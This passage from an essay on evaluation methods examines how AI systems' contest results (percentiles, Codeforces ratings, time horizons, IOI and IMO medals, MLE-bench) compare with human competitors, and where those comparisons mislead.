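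Later papers, such as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), cite the corrected percentiles, but these are also estimates. The score of 298 may be wrong too, whichever group it is compared with, because Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how its essays had been graded. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so none of these figures indicates what current models can do.

### Remedies and their limits

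The easiest remedy is to publish how many teams registered, how many attempted a task and how many solved one, along with the AI system's rank within each group. An evaluator should also explain how ties count. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark on a biology exam, but OpenAI put it at only the 85th percentile because 15% of students got the same mark. At PicoCTF in 2026, the top 50 teams all completed every challenge, so an AI system that did the same could be described as joint first or as 50th.

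Reporting several bands helps readers who are interested in different groups of competitors. The evaluator should choose the bands before seeing the AI system's result, or they will be tempted to publish the most striking one. Bands are also better defined by something known before the contest, such as a rating or past results. A band such as NeuroGrid's top 5% includes some teams that were lucky that day, and those teams might not give the same ratio in another contest.

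An evaluator who knows more about the entrants can restrict the sample or weight it. About 30% of PicoCTF's participants in 2026 were in middle or high school. If an AI system would beat 95% of these pupils and 70% of everyone else, it would beat about 78% of all participants. To compare the system with a population in which only 10% are pupils, the evaluator can reduce the pupils' share of the total weight from 30% to 10%, which lowers the figure to 72.5%. Excluding the pupils lowers it to 70%.

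This requires data that organisers often don't collect or release. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found detailed data for only six of their 22 contests.

Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how hard people tried, and it doesn't make fields from different years comparable. In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The entrants, their preparation, their tools and the challenges had all changed, and Help Net Security notes that the data can't separate their effects. An AI system that kept the same rank over those two years might have improved a great deal or hardly at all.

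People who never enter are even harder to account for. Suppose that one security professional in ten takes part in contests, and that an AI system beats 80% of those who do. The share of the whole profession it beats could be anywhere from 8%, if it would lose to everyone who doesn't take part, to 98%, if it would beat them all. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but an evaluator needs evidence from outside the contest to estimate it.

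## Whether a comparison holds from easy tasks to hard ones

Even a well-chosen group of competitors attempts only the tasks that the organisers set. To predict how an AI system would do on other tasks, an evaluator has to order tasks by difficulty. Competitions offer three measures of difficulty: solve rate, difficulty rating and solve time.

All three measures come from people, so applying them to an AI system assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. If that is true, a single rating predicts how the system will do on both easy and hard problems. A system rated 2000 should solve nearly every problem rated 1200, half of those rated 2000 and almost none of those rated 3000. Otherwise, the rating is an average over successes and failures that the human scale does not predict, and a different choice of tasks could change it a lot.

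### Difficulty tiers and problem types in LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues provided a good test of this assumption in June 2025 with LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. They collected each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers. They sorted the problems by difficulty rating into easy (up to 2000), medium (above 2000, up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). Olympiad medallists then labelled each problem with the skills it required.

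The best model was OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with an estimated rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones, but no model solved any of the hard ones. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues concluded that human experts still excelled in areas where models failed.

The zero is not very surprising for a model rated 2116. Under the Elo formula, a person with that rating has less than a 1% chance of solving any problem rated above 3000, and even someone rated 2700 would solve fewer than one in six. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues say that such problems defeat more than 99.9% of participants. The result does show that o4-mini-high was much weaker than the very best contestants, as its rating already implied.

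The results on the other two tiers are odder, because the model seems to have solved more medium problems and fewer easy ones than a person with its rating would have. A person rated 2116 would solve 53% of the medium problems only if those problems were typically rated about 2090, near the bottom of a tier that goes up to 3000. The same person would have a 95% chance of solving a problem rated 1600 and so should rarely miss an easy one. Time limits may be part of the reason, because difficulty ratings reflect what people solve before a contest ends.

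Differences between types of problem are better evidence against the assumption. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues distinguish problems that depend mainly on knowledge, on step-by-step logic, or on observation. One knowledge problem is routine for anyone who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm. One observation problem describes a game played on a row of coloured cells. The contestant has to notice a hidden pattern in who wins, and the program then takes only about twenty lines.

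The models' ratings varied more across problem types than people's ratings, which were fairly consistent. On combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a way of storing data so that ranges can be queried quickly), o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, which starts at a rating of 2400. Baggio and colleagues place that rating in the top 1% of active participants. On interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judging system, o4-mini-high's rating fell to around 1500. Most of the models fell below 1500 on game theory and greedy algorithms.

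These differences are large enough to reverse the order of difficulty. The table uses the average difficulty of two types of problem in the set and assumes the model's rating is 2400 on the first type and 1500 on the second.

| Type of problem | Average difficulty rating | Chance for a person rated 2116 | Chance for o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 2431 | 14% | 46% |
| Interactive | 2152 | 45% | 2% |

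An evaluator who knew only that the model was rated 2116 would expect it to do much better on the interactive problem. The figure of 1500 is rough because the set contained only 21 interactive problems, but it would have to be wrong by many hundreds of points for the model's order to match the human one.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that models do well where they can combine standard templates, which appear verbatim in their training data. They also compared 125 failed submissions from another model, o3-mini, with 125 from people of similar rating. The model's submissions were more often based on a wrong idea, but it was relatively good at turning ideas into working code. Contestants with the same rating can therefore fail for different reasons, which is a problem when the rating is used to predict performance at a different kind of work.

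### The hard tier since 2025

The zero scores are now out of date. Yang and colleagues published scores for later models on problems from the first and second quarters of 2025, along with Codeforces ratings estimated from 40 rounds. Each cell of the table shows the first-quarter score, then the second-quarter score.

| Model | Estimated rating | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2266 | 85%, 85% | 52%, 30% | 0%, 0% |
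| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2353 | 90%, 89% | 48%, 43% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2440 | 94%, 95% | 70%, 46% | 6%, 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2590 | 97%, 92% | 75%, 60% | 6%, 23% |

Every model did better on easy problems than on medium ones, and worst on hard ones, so the assumption broadly holds. It is less reliable within a tier. All four models did worse on the second quarter's medium problems than on the first quarter's, o4-mini-high by 22 percentage points, although both sets fell within the same range of difficulty ratings.

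The hard tier is very small. The percentages fit a set of 17 hard problems in the first quarter and 13 in the second, which would mean that GPT-5.2 solved one and then three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the same model solved 33% of the hard problems from the third quarter. A reader noted in a comment under the post that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Experts the institute surveyed in November and December 2025 gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score in 2026, and did not expect 33% until the end of 2030.

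If these counts are right, GPT-5.2 solved nine of 45 hard problems, or 20%. A person would need a rating of at least 2760 to do that in a contest, well above the model's estimated 2590. With so few problems, the difference could be due to luck, but there is no longer any sign that models do worse on hard problems than their ratings imply.

GPT-5.2 is now an old model. Newer models score much higher on the whole set, but an overall score may not show how a model did on the hard tier. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro. If hard problems made up 9% of the set, as they seem to have done in the first half of 2025, a model could reach that figure by solving about 92% of the other problems and none of the hard ones.

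### *When Elo Lies*

If a system's strengths differ from people's, its rating should vary with the contests an evaluator picks. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this and two other sources of variation in *When Elo Lies*. They start with DeepSeek-R1, whose Codeforces rating was 2029 in its initial release and 1530 in a later report on the same version. That is roughly the difference between the top 2% of contestants and the top 13%.

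They collected 79 Codeforces contests held between February and September 2025. The site keeps its full tests secret, so Zheng, Dong and colleagues had language models write new test inputs and ran official solutions to get the correct outputs. Where a problem had more than one valid answer, a model also wrote the program that checked it. After dropping contests with problems they could not check, they had 37 contests, 260 problems and 13,691 tests. (Their breakdown by division adds up to 35 contests.)

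The experiments used eight contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, and rated five models by the CodeElo method. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

| What changed | Largest difference | A smaller difference |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the contests | 1,122 points (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 554 points (MiniMax-M2) |
| Order of submissions | 394 points (Qwen3-235B, in one round) | 17 points (DeepSeek-V3.1, on average, with the fewest attempts) |
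| Repeated run on the same contests | 349 points (MiniMax-M2) | 29 points (Kimi K2) |

A model loses points only for failures before a success, so its score depends on whether the evaluator counts its correct attempt as the first or the last. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared these two extremes with three, six and nine attempts per problem. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average gap between them grew from 17 points to 70 as the number of attempts rose, because more failures could come before the success. This bias is easy to remove by averaging over every possible order, as Wang and colleagues did.

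Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran each model three times on the same eight contests to measure the variation between runs. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, so an evaluator who ran it only once could have reported any of these. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for those two runs differed by 1,348 points.

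The largest gap between divisions in the study is 1,122 points, between DeepSeek-V3.1's average of 2070 in Division 2 and its average of 948 in Division 4. It is also the least reliable. Each division has only two contests, so one bad result can sharply lower an average. If single-contest ratings have a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, as Quan and colleagues found with CodeElo, the difference between two averages of two contests has the same standard deviation. Five models and six pairs of divisions also allow 30 comparisons, and the largest of 30 will be big even if division makes no difference.

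It is also strange that DeepSeek-V3.1 rated lower in Division 4 than in Division 2. Division 4 has the easiest problems, and a model rated 2070 in Division 2 should come close to winning there. In CodeElo's much larger sample, o1-mini got higher ratings in the easier divisions. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have failed a few simple problems, or the generated tests or checkers may have rejected correct answers. Zheng, Dong and colleagues warn mainly of the opposite error, in which their tests miss an unusual case and accept a wrong program.

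The two experiments on divisions and repeated runs also counted every failed attempt before the successful one, which gives the lowest rating the rules allow. Because of these limits, the study is better evidence that a rating from a handful of contests is unreliable than that division alone can move a rating by more than 1,000 points. CodeElo's gap of 709 points between kinds of contest is a safer estimate of the effect of division, because it is based on 54 contests.

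Zheng, Dong and colleagues recommend that evaluators use a standard set of contests, fix the order of submissions, run each model several times and publish all these choices. That would make two models' ratings comparable, but it would not make either rating a good guide to contests outside the standard set.

### Why a weak field cannot measure a strong entrant

A rank is informative about a system only if some contestants finish ahead of it and others behind. This limit explains some of the variation between divisions more simply than the system's strengths and weaknesses do.

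Suppose 1,000 people rated 1200 enter a contest. On average, about ten of them should finish ahead of a system rated 2000, one ahead of a system rated 2400, and 0.1 ahead of a system rated 2800. The evaluator can distinguish the system rated 2000 from the other two quite well. But the system rated 2400 would win outright 37% of the time and the one rated 2800 about 90% of the time, so a single win is weak evidence of which of these two entered.

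More contestants of the same standard would help in theory, but the formula is least reliable when the skill gap is this wide. When a very strong system loses to a beginner, the likely reason is a misread instruction or a program that was slightly too slow, which has little to do with how the system would do against experts. Also, once a system has solved every problem in the contest, its score can't go any higher.

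*When Elo Lies* contains a probable example of a rating ceiling. Kimi K2's rating averaged 2388.5 in Division 1 and MiniMax-M2's averaged 2054, but in Division 4 both averaged exactly 1500.5. Two different models are unlikely to match to the decimal place by chance. Each may have finished first in both Division 4 contests and received the highest rating the calculation could return.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers' report on an open model, includes a test of 53 problems from Division 2 contests. It cautions that the best models now do so well in that division that their ratings may be statistical outliers.

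A strong field also measures a weak entrant poorly. Division 1 contests are for people rated 1900 and above, and many of the problems are far too hard for anyone rated lower. DeepSeek-V3.1 received ratings of 1098 and 909 in its two Division 1 rounds, and one extra solved problem made a difference of 1,348 points. Its rating in such a contest could be around 1000 or well over 2000, but is unlikely to fall in between. MiniMax-M2's ratings in that division vary just as widely. They average 2054, but the published standard deviation of 1,352 across two contests implies that they were about 3010 and 1098.

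For most of the history of these comparisons, evaluators looking for a field in which the system would finish near the middle had to avoid contests that were too hard for it, but now they have to find strong enough competitors.

### Palisade's one-hour time horizon

Solve times seem to avoid these problems because they don't depend on who else entered. Petrov and Volkov at Palisade used them to estimate that AI agents could solve hacking challenges that took people about an hour.

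They followed the method that METR had developed for software tasks. For each challenge, an evaluator needs a typical human time and a record of whether AI solved it. The evaluator then fits a curve for the chance of success, such as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon and k equal to 1 would solve 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

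The horizon is the point where the fitted success curve crosses 50%, so locating it requires both successes and failures. At AI vs. Humans, Palisade's first event, the best agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so almost any long horizon would have fit the results. At Cyber Apocalypse, the best agent solved 20 of 62, which left enough failures to locate the horizon.

The human times were Hack The Box's medians, measured from when a participant first accessed a challenge to when they got the flag. When Petrov and Volkov varied the share of top human teams they counted as experts, the horizon stayed at a similar order of magnitude.

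That is somewhat reassuring, but an order of magnitude is a wide margin. Horizons of 30 minutes and three hours would both fall within it, and we would draw quite different conclusions about an agent from each. Some of the stability may also come from the data, because nearly everyone who finishes the hardest challenges is in a strong team, so removing the weaker teams barely changes those times.

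The method also assumes, as a difficulty rating does, that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Palisade's agents often failed because their software could not interact with external machines, a problem unrelated to how long a task takes people. With better software, the same model might have had a longer time horizon.

### Teams that never finish

A median solve time covers only the teams that submitted the flag. That is most of the teams that tried an easy challenge, but it can be a small minority of those that tried a hard one, so the median for a hard challenge may not reflect how most teams did.

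Suppose 1,000 teams try a challenge and 50 solve it, with a median time of 2 hours. That median covers only the teams that solved it, and the median of all 1,000 teams never finished, though an evaluator might still list the challenge as a two-hour task. The solve times of the other 950 teams are censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that each is longer than the time the team spent.

Leaving out the 950 teams that stopped without solving the task makes it look far too quick. Treating them as if they had solved it when they stopped is also wrong, and could make the task look even quicker, because many teams give up early. Survival analysis uses the fact that each of these teams had not solved the task by the time it stopped. Medical researchers developed the method to study how long patients live when some leave a trial before it ends.

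To apply it, the evaluator needs to know when each team stopped. Suppose the 1,000 teams behaved as follows, and any team that gave up did so at the end of a period.

| Period | Teams working at the start | Solved it | Gave up | Estimated share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1,000 | 10 | 600 | 99% |
| Second hour | 390 | 15 | 200 | 95% |
| Hours 3 and 4 | 175 | 15 | 100 | 87% |
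| Hours 5 to 8 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 73% |

In the first hour, 10 of 1,000 teams succeeded, so 99% had not. In the second hour, 15 of the remaining 390 succeeded, or 3.8%, which lowers the estimated share that had not succeeded from 99% to about 95%. The evaluator repeats this for each later hour, dividing the number of teams that solved the challenge by the number still trying. This is a simplified form of the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method in the field.

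An estimated 27% of teams would have solved the challenge by the end of the eighth hour if all of them had kept going. The median solving time is therefore longer than eight hours, but the data can't show by how much. If teams continued to succeed at the rate of the last few hours, about 4.5% per hour, half would have finished after roughly 16 hours. Assuming one constant rate from the beginning gives about 27 hours. Either way, the "two-hour task" would take a typical team at least four times as long.

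The calculation assumes that the teams that gave up would have done as well as those that stayed. This is doubtful, because people often give up when they have no idea how to proceed. If none of the 950 could ever have solved the challenge, only 5% of teams would eventually solve it, and the median team never would, however long it had. But some teams stop because they have to go to work or have chosen an easier challenge. An evaluator could ask teams why they stopped, or at least report the solve rate next to the median time.

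Censoring makes the estimated horizon too short, so AI looks less capable on this measure. An agent that solves the invented challenge would get credit for a two-hour task, even though a typical team would need 16 hours or more. Censoring understates times most for the hardest challenges, because the fewest teams finish them.

Idle time, by contrast, makes tasks look longer than they are, so an AI system that solves them looks more capable than it is. If a team opens a challenge at ten in the evening, works for an hour, sleeps for eight and finishes after another hour in the morning, its recorded time is ten hours for two hours of work. The same error occurs when a team downloads all the challenges at the start. If it opens ten together and spends half an hour on each in turn, the recorded time is half an hour for the first and five hours for the last, with a median of 2 hours 45 minutes.

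Team size is a third source of error. If five people work on one challenge for an hour, they spend five person-hours, but the elapsed time is one hour.

Evaluators can't expect these errors to cancel out, because their sizes depend on how many teams gave up, how long the event lasted and how people divided their work, all of which differ between contests. Cyber Apocalypse ran for five days, so teams had plenty of time to sleep, whereas idle time can hardly matter in a four-hour contest. An evaluator who wants the horizon to measure hours of actual work needs activity logs or a panel of people who record their time. Even a panel does not remove censoring. METR's baseline for software tasks came from paid professionals, and it too used only successful attempts.

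### Tasks that everyone solves, and tasks that nobody does

All three measures depend on some people succeeding and others failing, so they lose their meaning as a task approaches the point where everyone succeeds or everyone fails. AI systems have now reached tasks at both extremes.

An easy task that every system solves can't show which system is better. LiveCodeBench is an older and easier set of problems than LiveCodeBench Pro. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page lists a top score of 90.5% in September 2026, with the next two models less than 1.1 points behind. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

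*BenchEvolver* (2026) found that frontier models had saturated 57 of 80 problems that this older set labels hard, and used AI to turn saturated problems into more difficult versions. On the hard problems it started from, GPT-5.4 scored 94.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.7%. On the new versions, they scored 49.7% and 23.2%, so the gap between them grew from 11 points to more than 26. Part of the fall in both scores comes from the method, which kept only problems that passed a difficulty filter. The new problems make it possible to tell the models apart again, but they have no contest standings to provide a human baseline.

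Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems in seven hours at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2026, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

No finalist solved problem C or E, so the two are equally difficult on the human scale. They were very different for the system, which, according to The Decoder, solved A, B and C quickly, took about three hours over D, and finished E last. D therefore took the system much longer than C, even though at least one finalist apparently solved D and none solved C. This is only one small reversal, based on 12 contestants who may have chosen to spend their time on different problems. But it is the same kind of reversal as in LiveCodeBench Pro, with a much stronger system and a much stronger field.

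A solve rate of zero out of 12 also fits a fairly wide range of difficulty. If 22% of people at this skill level could solve a problem, a group of 12 would still all fail about 5% of the time. The results set a lower limit on an unsolved problem's difficulty rating but no upper limit, and all of its solve times are censored.

The system won every available point, so its score doesn't show how far ahead it was, and any estimate is a matter of judgement. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had typically solved everything in under an hour, so those contests were already no longer useful for measuring it. In the heuristic division, where programs compete for the best solution to an open-ended problem and there is no full score, the 2025 winner Przemysław Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match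 the AI's result, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. Organisers could measure this by letting the finalists continue after the contest and recording when, if ever, they caught up.

### Medal lines

Medals are a popular way to avoid these difficulties because everyone understands a gold medal and it seems to mark a fixed level of skill, but the IOI awards medals by rank. About the top twelfth of contestants get gold, the next sixth get silver and the next quarter get bronze, whatever their scores.

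The cutoff for a gold medal changes every year. It was 438.30 points out of 600 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026. A score of 400 would have missed gold at the first olympiad and won it comfortably at the second, so an AI system that scored 400 at both would appear to have reached gold-medal level without improving its score. The cutoff may have dropped by 77 points because the tasks were harder, the contestants were weaker, or both, and the cutoffs alone can't show which. Only a result far from both cutoffs avoids this problem, such as the 535.4 that Ficek and colleagues report for Nvidia's system in 2026.

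A medal also doesn't show which tasks an entrant solved. The small Nvidia model that Yang and colleagues tested on the 2025 tasks got full marks on two of the six problems, between 83 and 89 on two others, and 39 and 28.75 on the remaining two. A contestant with full marks on four problems, 39.28 on a fifth and zero on the sixth would have had the same total, 439.28, and the same medal.

The standard for gold is different at the ICPC World Finals, where only the top four teams receive it and problems earn no partial credit. In 2025 the fourth-placed team solved nine of the 12 problems. A system that partly solved every problem would have scored zero, although the same ability could have earned it hundreds of points at the IOI.

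## Whether people and AI systems took the same test

OpenAI entered a system named o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it scored 213 points, slightly below the middle of the field, under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the score rose to 362.14, enough for a gold medal.

### The conditions that can differ

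Few evaluators change a rule so drastically, but people and AI systems rarely work under identical conditions.

| Condition | Which side it tends to favour | Can both sides get the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | AI in short contests, people in long ones | Yes, but more chips do more work in an hour |
| Computing power and cost | AI | Not directly, since people don't run on chips |
| Number of attempts | AI if the evaluator allows more than the contest did, people if fewer | Yes for submissions, no for drafts |
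| Parallel copies | AI | Only by matching groups, such as five agents and five people |
| Tools and internet | The side with fewer restrictions | Yes for access, no for what each side remembers |
| Feedback from the judge | The side that gets more | Yes |
| Grading | AI, if its developer does the grading | Yes, if the same graders mark both |
| Publication | AI, if its developer decides | Yes, if the organisers publish every result |

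Small differences in clock time can matter, as Anthropic's late start showed, but even the same limit may affect people and AI systems very differently. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that took part in the 2026 IMO, where each session lasts four and a half hours. Within 100 minutes, the system had finished every proof it submitted, and it gained nothing from the remaining time. Nvidia let the search continue past the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours the system produced a better solution to Problem 6.

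Computing power has no human equivalent, but evaluators can report how much a system used. The Nvidia run used about 4,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), of which 1,464 were enough to find the submitted proofs. At an illustrative price of $5 per GPU-hour, the full run would have cost $24,000. Many developers give no such figures. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who sell a competing system, reasonably complain that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 omits the cost of the model's hacking results, although some challenges took up to 30 attempts.

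A limit on submissions doesn't limit how many programs are written before submitting. In 2024, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. Choosing 50 at random would have earned an average of 156 points instead of 213. Human contestants also discard ideas before submitting, but they can't write 10,000 complete programs in five hours. Organisers could limit drafts as well, but they would then have to decide whether an idea a contestant briefly considered counts as a draft.

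Feedback can matter as much as the number of attempts. The IOI's judge shows contestants their result on each subtask after every submission, and their score on a problem is the sum of their best results on each subtask. Ficek and colleagues tested an Nvidia model on the 2025 tasks with and without feedback. It averaged 304 points out of 600 with a single submission per problem and 502 with 50 submissions, sent in five rounds with feedback after each round. Only the second result would have earned a gold medal. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares IOI contestants with an AI solver that had one submission and no feedback, so its results probably understate how well the solver could have done in the contest.

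An AI system can also get feedback from a source other than the judge. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a system had an expected score of 334.6 on the 2026 IOI tasks when it revised its programs using the judge's results. With comments from an AI reviewer called ARBITER, its expected score was 385.46, which would have earned gold. Both versions stayed within the 50-submission limit, because reviews did not count as submissions.

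Rules on tools raise similar difficulties. Organisers of the IOI and ICPC search contestants and keep them on isolated networks, according to *FAIR* (2025), and an evaluator can easily deny an AI system internet access too. But Nvidia had trained its models with 22,000 past problems, which would take a student about 12 years to solve at five a day. The software around the model also affects the score. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives the results of one model, GLM-5.2, on the 2026 IMO problems, where gold required 29 points. The model averaged 20.7 in its provider's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, the system that the report introduces.

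Evaluators sometimes change the tasks. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) split each 2025 IOI problem into its subtasks and gave the AI system each one separately, with everything about the other subtasks removed. Contestants had to read the whole problem and decide which subtasks were worth their time. The split probably helped the system, although it also removed any hints that an easy subtask can give about a harder one.

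### Nvidia at the 2026 IOI

When an AI system enters a competition live, some of these conditions are settled in advance. The tasks are new, the contest's time limit applies, and the developer gets only one attempt, so it can't pick the best of several. Running the system on a past competition's tasks is cheaper, and an evaluator can repeat the run and average the results, but the evaluator also chooses the conditions, and the model may have seen the tasks before.

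Nvidia's run at the August 2026 IOI is one of the best-documented live results. Ficek and colleagues report that their system worked during the two five-hour sessions, before the problems were public. It had no internet access and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human score was Xu Qiwen's 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

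Nvidia specialised the system heavily for the contest. It started from a model with 550 billion parameters, trained it further on solutions and reasoning that GLM-5.2 had generated, and used the 2025 IOI to choose the settings. It also stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which reduced the model's score with a single submission by 6.6 percentage points on the 2025 tasks but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. Giving up accuracy for speed in this way helps only if one can produce a great many solutions and keep the best, which a contestant cannot do.

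The system could generate 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, or 1,800 in total. It submitted ten per round. To choose the last ten, it wrote its own test inputs, ran the programs on them and ranked the results. It used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once, or at most 7,600 GPU-hours over the full ten hours.

Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources in this comparison were not equal. They also state in a footnote that the system was not an official contestant and that the IOI did not supervise the run, so the claim of equal limits depends on Nvidia's word.

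The result of a single run can also depend on luck. After the contest, Nvidia ran its standard procedure, without the contest-specific changes, five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The system would usually have beaten Xu, but it would have finished behind him in at least one of the five runs. The live score was about 14 points above the average but within this range, so the contest-specific changes may have added about 14 points or nothing.

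### OpenAI at the 2025 IOI and ICPC

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that only five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) finished ahead of OpenAI's system. The system had the same limits as the contestants, five hours and 50 submissions. It combined several general-purpose models, and OpenAI said it had not trained any of them specifically for the IOI, whereas Nvidia did train specifically for it a year later.

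OpenAI's system took part online, which limits what outsiders can confirm. According to the minutes of IOI (2025), staff at the contest site would check that onsite AI systems had no internet access or meaningful human help, while online entrants were on the "honour system" and had to say in their announcements that nobody had verified or supervised their run. One company competed onsite, and two competed remotely, starting an hour after the contestants.

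At the ICPC World Finals a month later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that the system received the problems in the same PDF files as the human teams and chose its own submissions. It solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* adds that GPT-5 wrote the 11 solutions, and that an unreleased experimental model selected them and solved the hardest problem.

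The eight failed submissions would have added 160 minutes to a human team's penalty time, but penalty time only breaks ties, and no human team had solved as many problems. The three people on each human team had to share one computer, which was a larger inequality. OpenAI disclosed how the models divided the work but not how much computing power they used, so its results can't be compared with Nvidia's on cost.

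The IOI considered supervising AI entrants more closely in 2026. According to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), its president wanted a more formal AI contest that August. The committee set up a working group but had not yet agreed to hold the contest.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have since scored 100% in replays of a set of IOI problems, at $5.31 and $6.50 per test, according to Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) page, updated on October 29. These costs suggest that a system no longer needs hundreds of chips to do well on such problems. The scores don't show that either model would have scored 600 in Tashkent, because a live entrant gets only one chance and can't have seen the tasks.

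### Replaying old Kaggle contests with MLE-bench

Once a contest has ended, AI systems can only take it as a replay. MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024, tests AI agents on 75 old Kaggle contests. An agent receives the contest's description and data, trains a model and submits predictions. The benchmark scores the predictions and ranks the score against the final human leaderboard.

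It then awards a medal under Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams. In a contest with 5,000 teams, the top 20 get gold, the rest of the top 250 get silver and the rest of the top 500 get bronze. In a contest with fewer than 100 teams, bronze extends to the top 40%. An agent's overall result is the share of contests in which it wins any medal, so a bronze for beating 60% of the teams in a small contest counts as much as a gold in a contest with thousands of teams.

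The agent usually takes a different test from the human entrants. Kaggle keeps the answers to most of its test sets secret, so Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data as a new test set. This hurts the agent by leaving it less data to learn from. But it can also make the agent's test easier, because the new test cases come from the same source as the training data, whereas Kaggle's test set may have come from a later period or a different place.

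An agent could also gain or lose a medal by chance, depending on which cases are in the new test set. If a program classifies 90% of 1,000 test cases correctly, its score has a standard error of almost one percentage point. The gaps between medals can be smaller than that, as they were in Kaggle's contest on toxic comments.

Kaggle's winners often publish their methods and code, and a language model may have been trained on them, which would give an AI agent an advantage over the original competitors. Chan and colleagues found no link between how familiar GPT-4o was with a contest and how well it did, but this doesn't rule out a benefit for later models, which may have memorised more and be better at using it.

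Newer tools also help the agent. The toxic-comment contest ended in early 2018, months before Google released BERT, a language model that greatly improved automatic text classification. An agent can use BERT or one of its successors, which the human entrants didn't have. Beating their scores shows that the agent can do useful work with current tools, but not that it is better than the people were.

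Other conditions favour people, who had weeks or months and could check their progress on a public leaderboard, while agents in the standard setup get 24 hours and no leaderboard. When the benchmark came out, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of contests. Counting the best of eight attempts at each contest raised this to 34.1%.

Those figures are two years old. In the more recent Kaggle tests by Gideoni and colleagues, repeatedly sampling programs from a language model matched or beat purpose-built search systems given the same running time. An agent's search method may therefore matter less than its running time.

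### Who graded the olympiad proofs

IMO contestants write proofs, which experts mark out of 7 per problem, whereas a computer can score predictions and programs. At the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) said that IMO coordinators, who mark the contestants' work, had officially graded and certified its result. OpenAI did not enter. According to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, three former medallists checked its proofs.

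Some people involved in the olympiad thought even official grading meant less than it seemed to. One coordinator wrote in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders and discuss borderline cases. Another attendee, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Neither showed that a mark was wrong, and both OpenAI and Google could well have deserved their 35 points. But marks from one or two coordinators are less reliable than marks from the full process. The Sizzle reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, also said the organisation could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

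In 2026, several companies announced better results. The table shows who graded them.

| System | Points out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
| Nvidia's system | 30 | Official IMO graders, according to Nvidia |
| Four models tested by an investor | 42 each | AI agents |
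| GLM-5.2 in AutoFyn | 32.0 on average | Another AI model, with a review by three past medallists |

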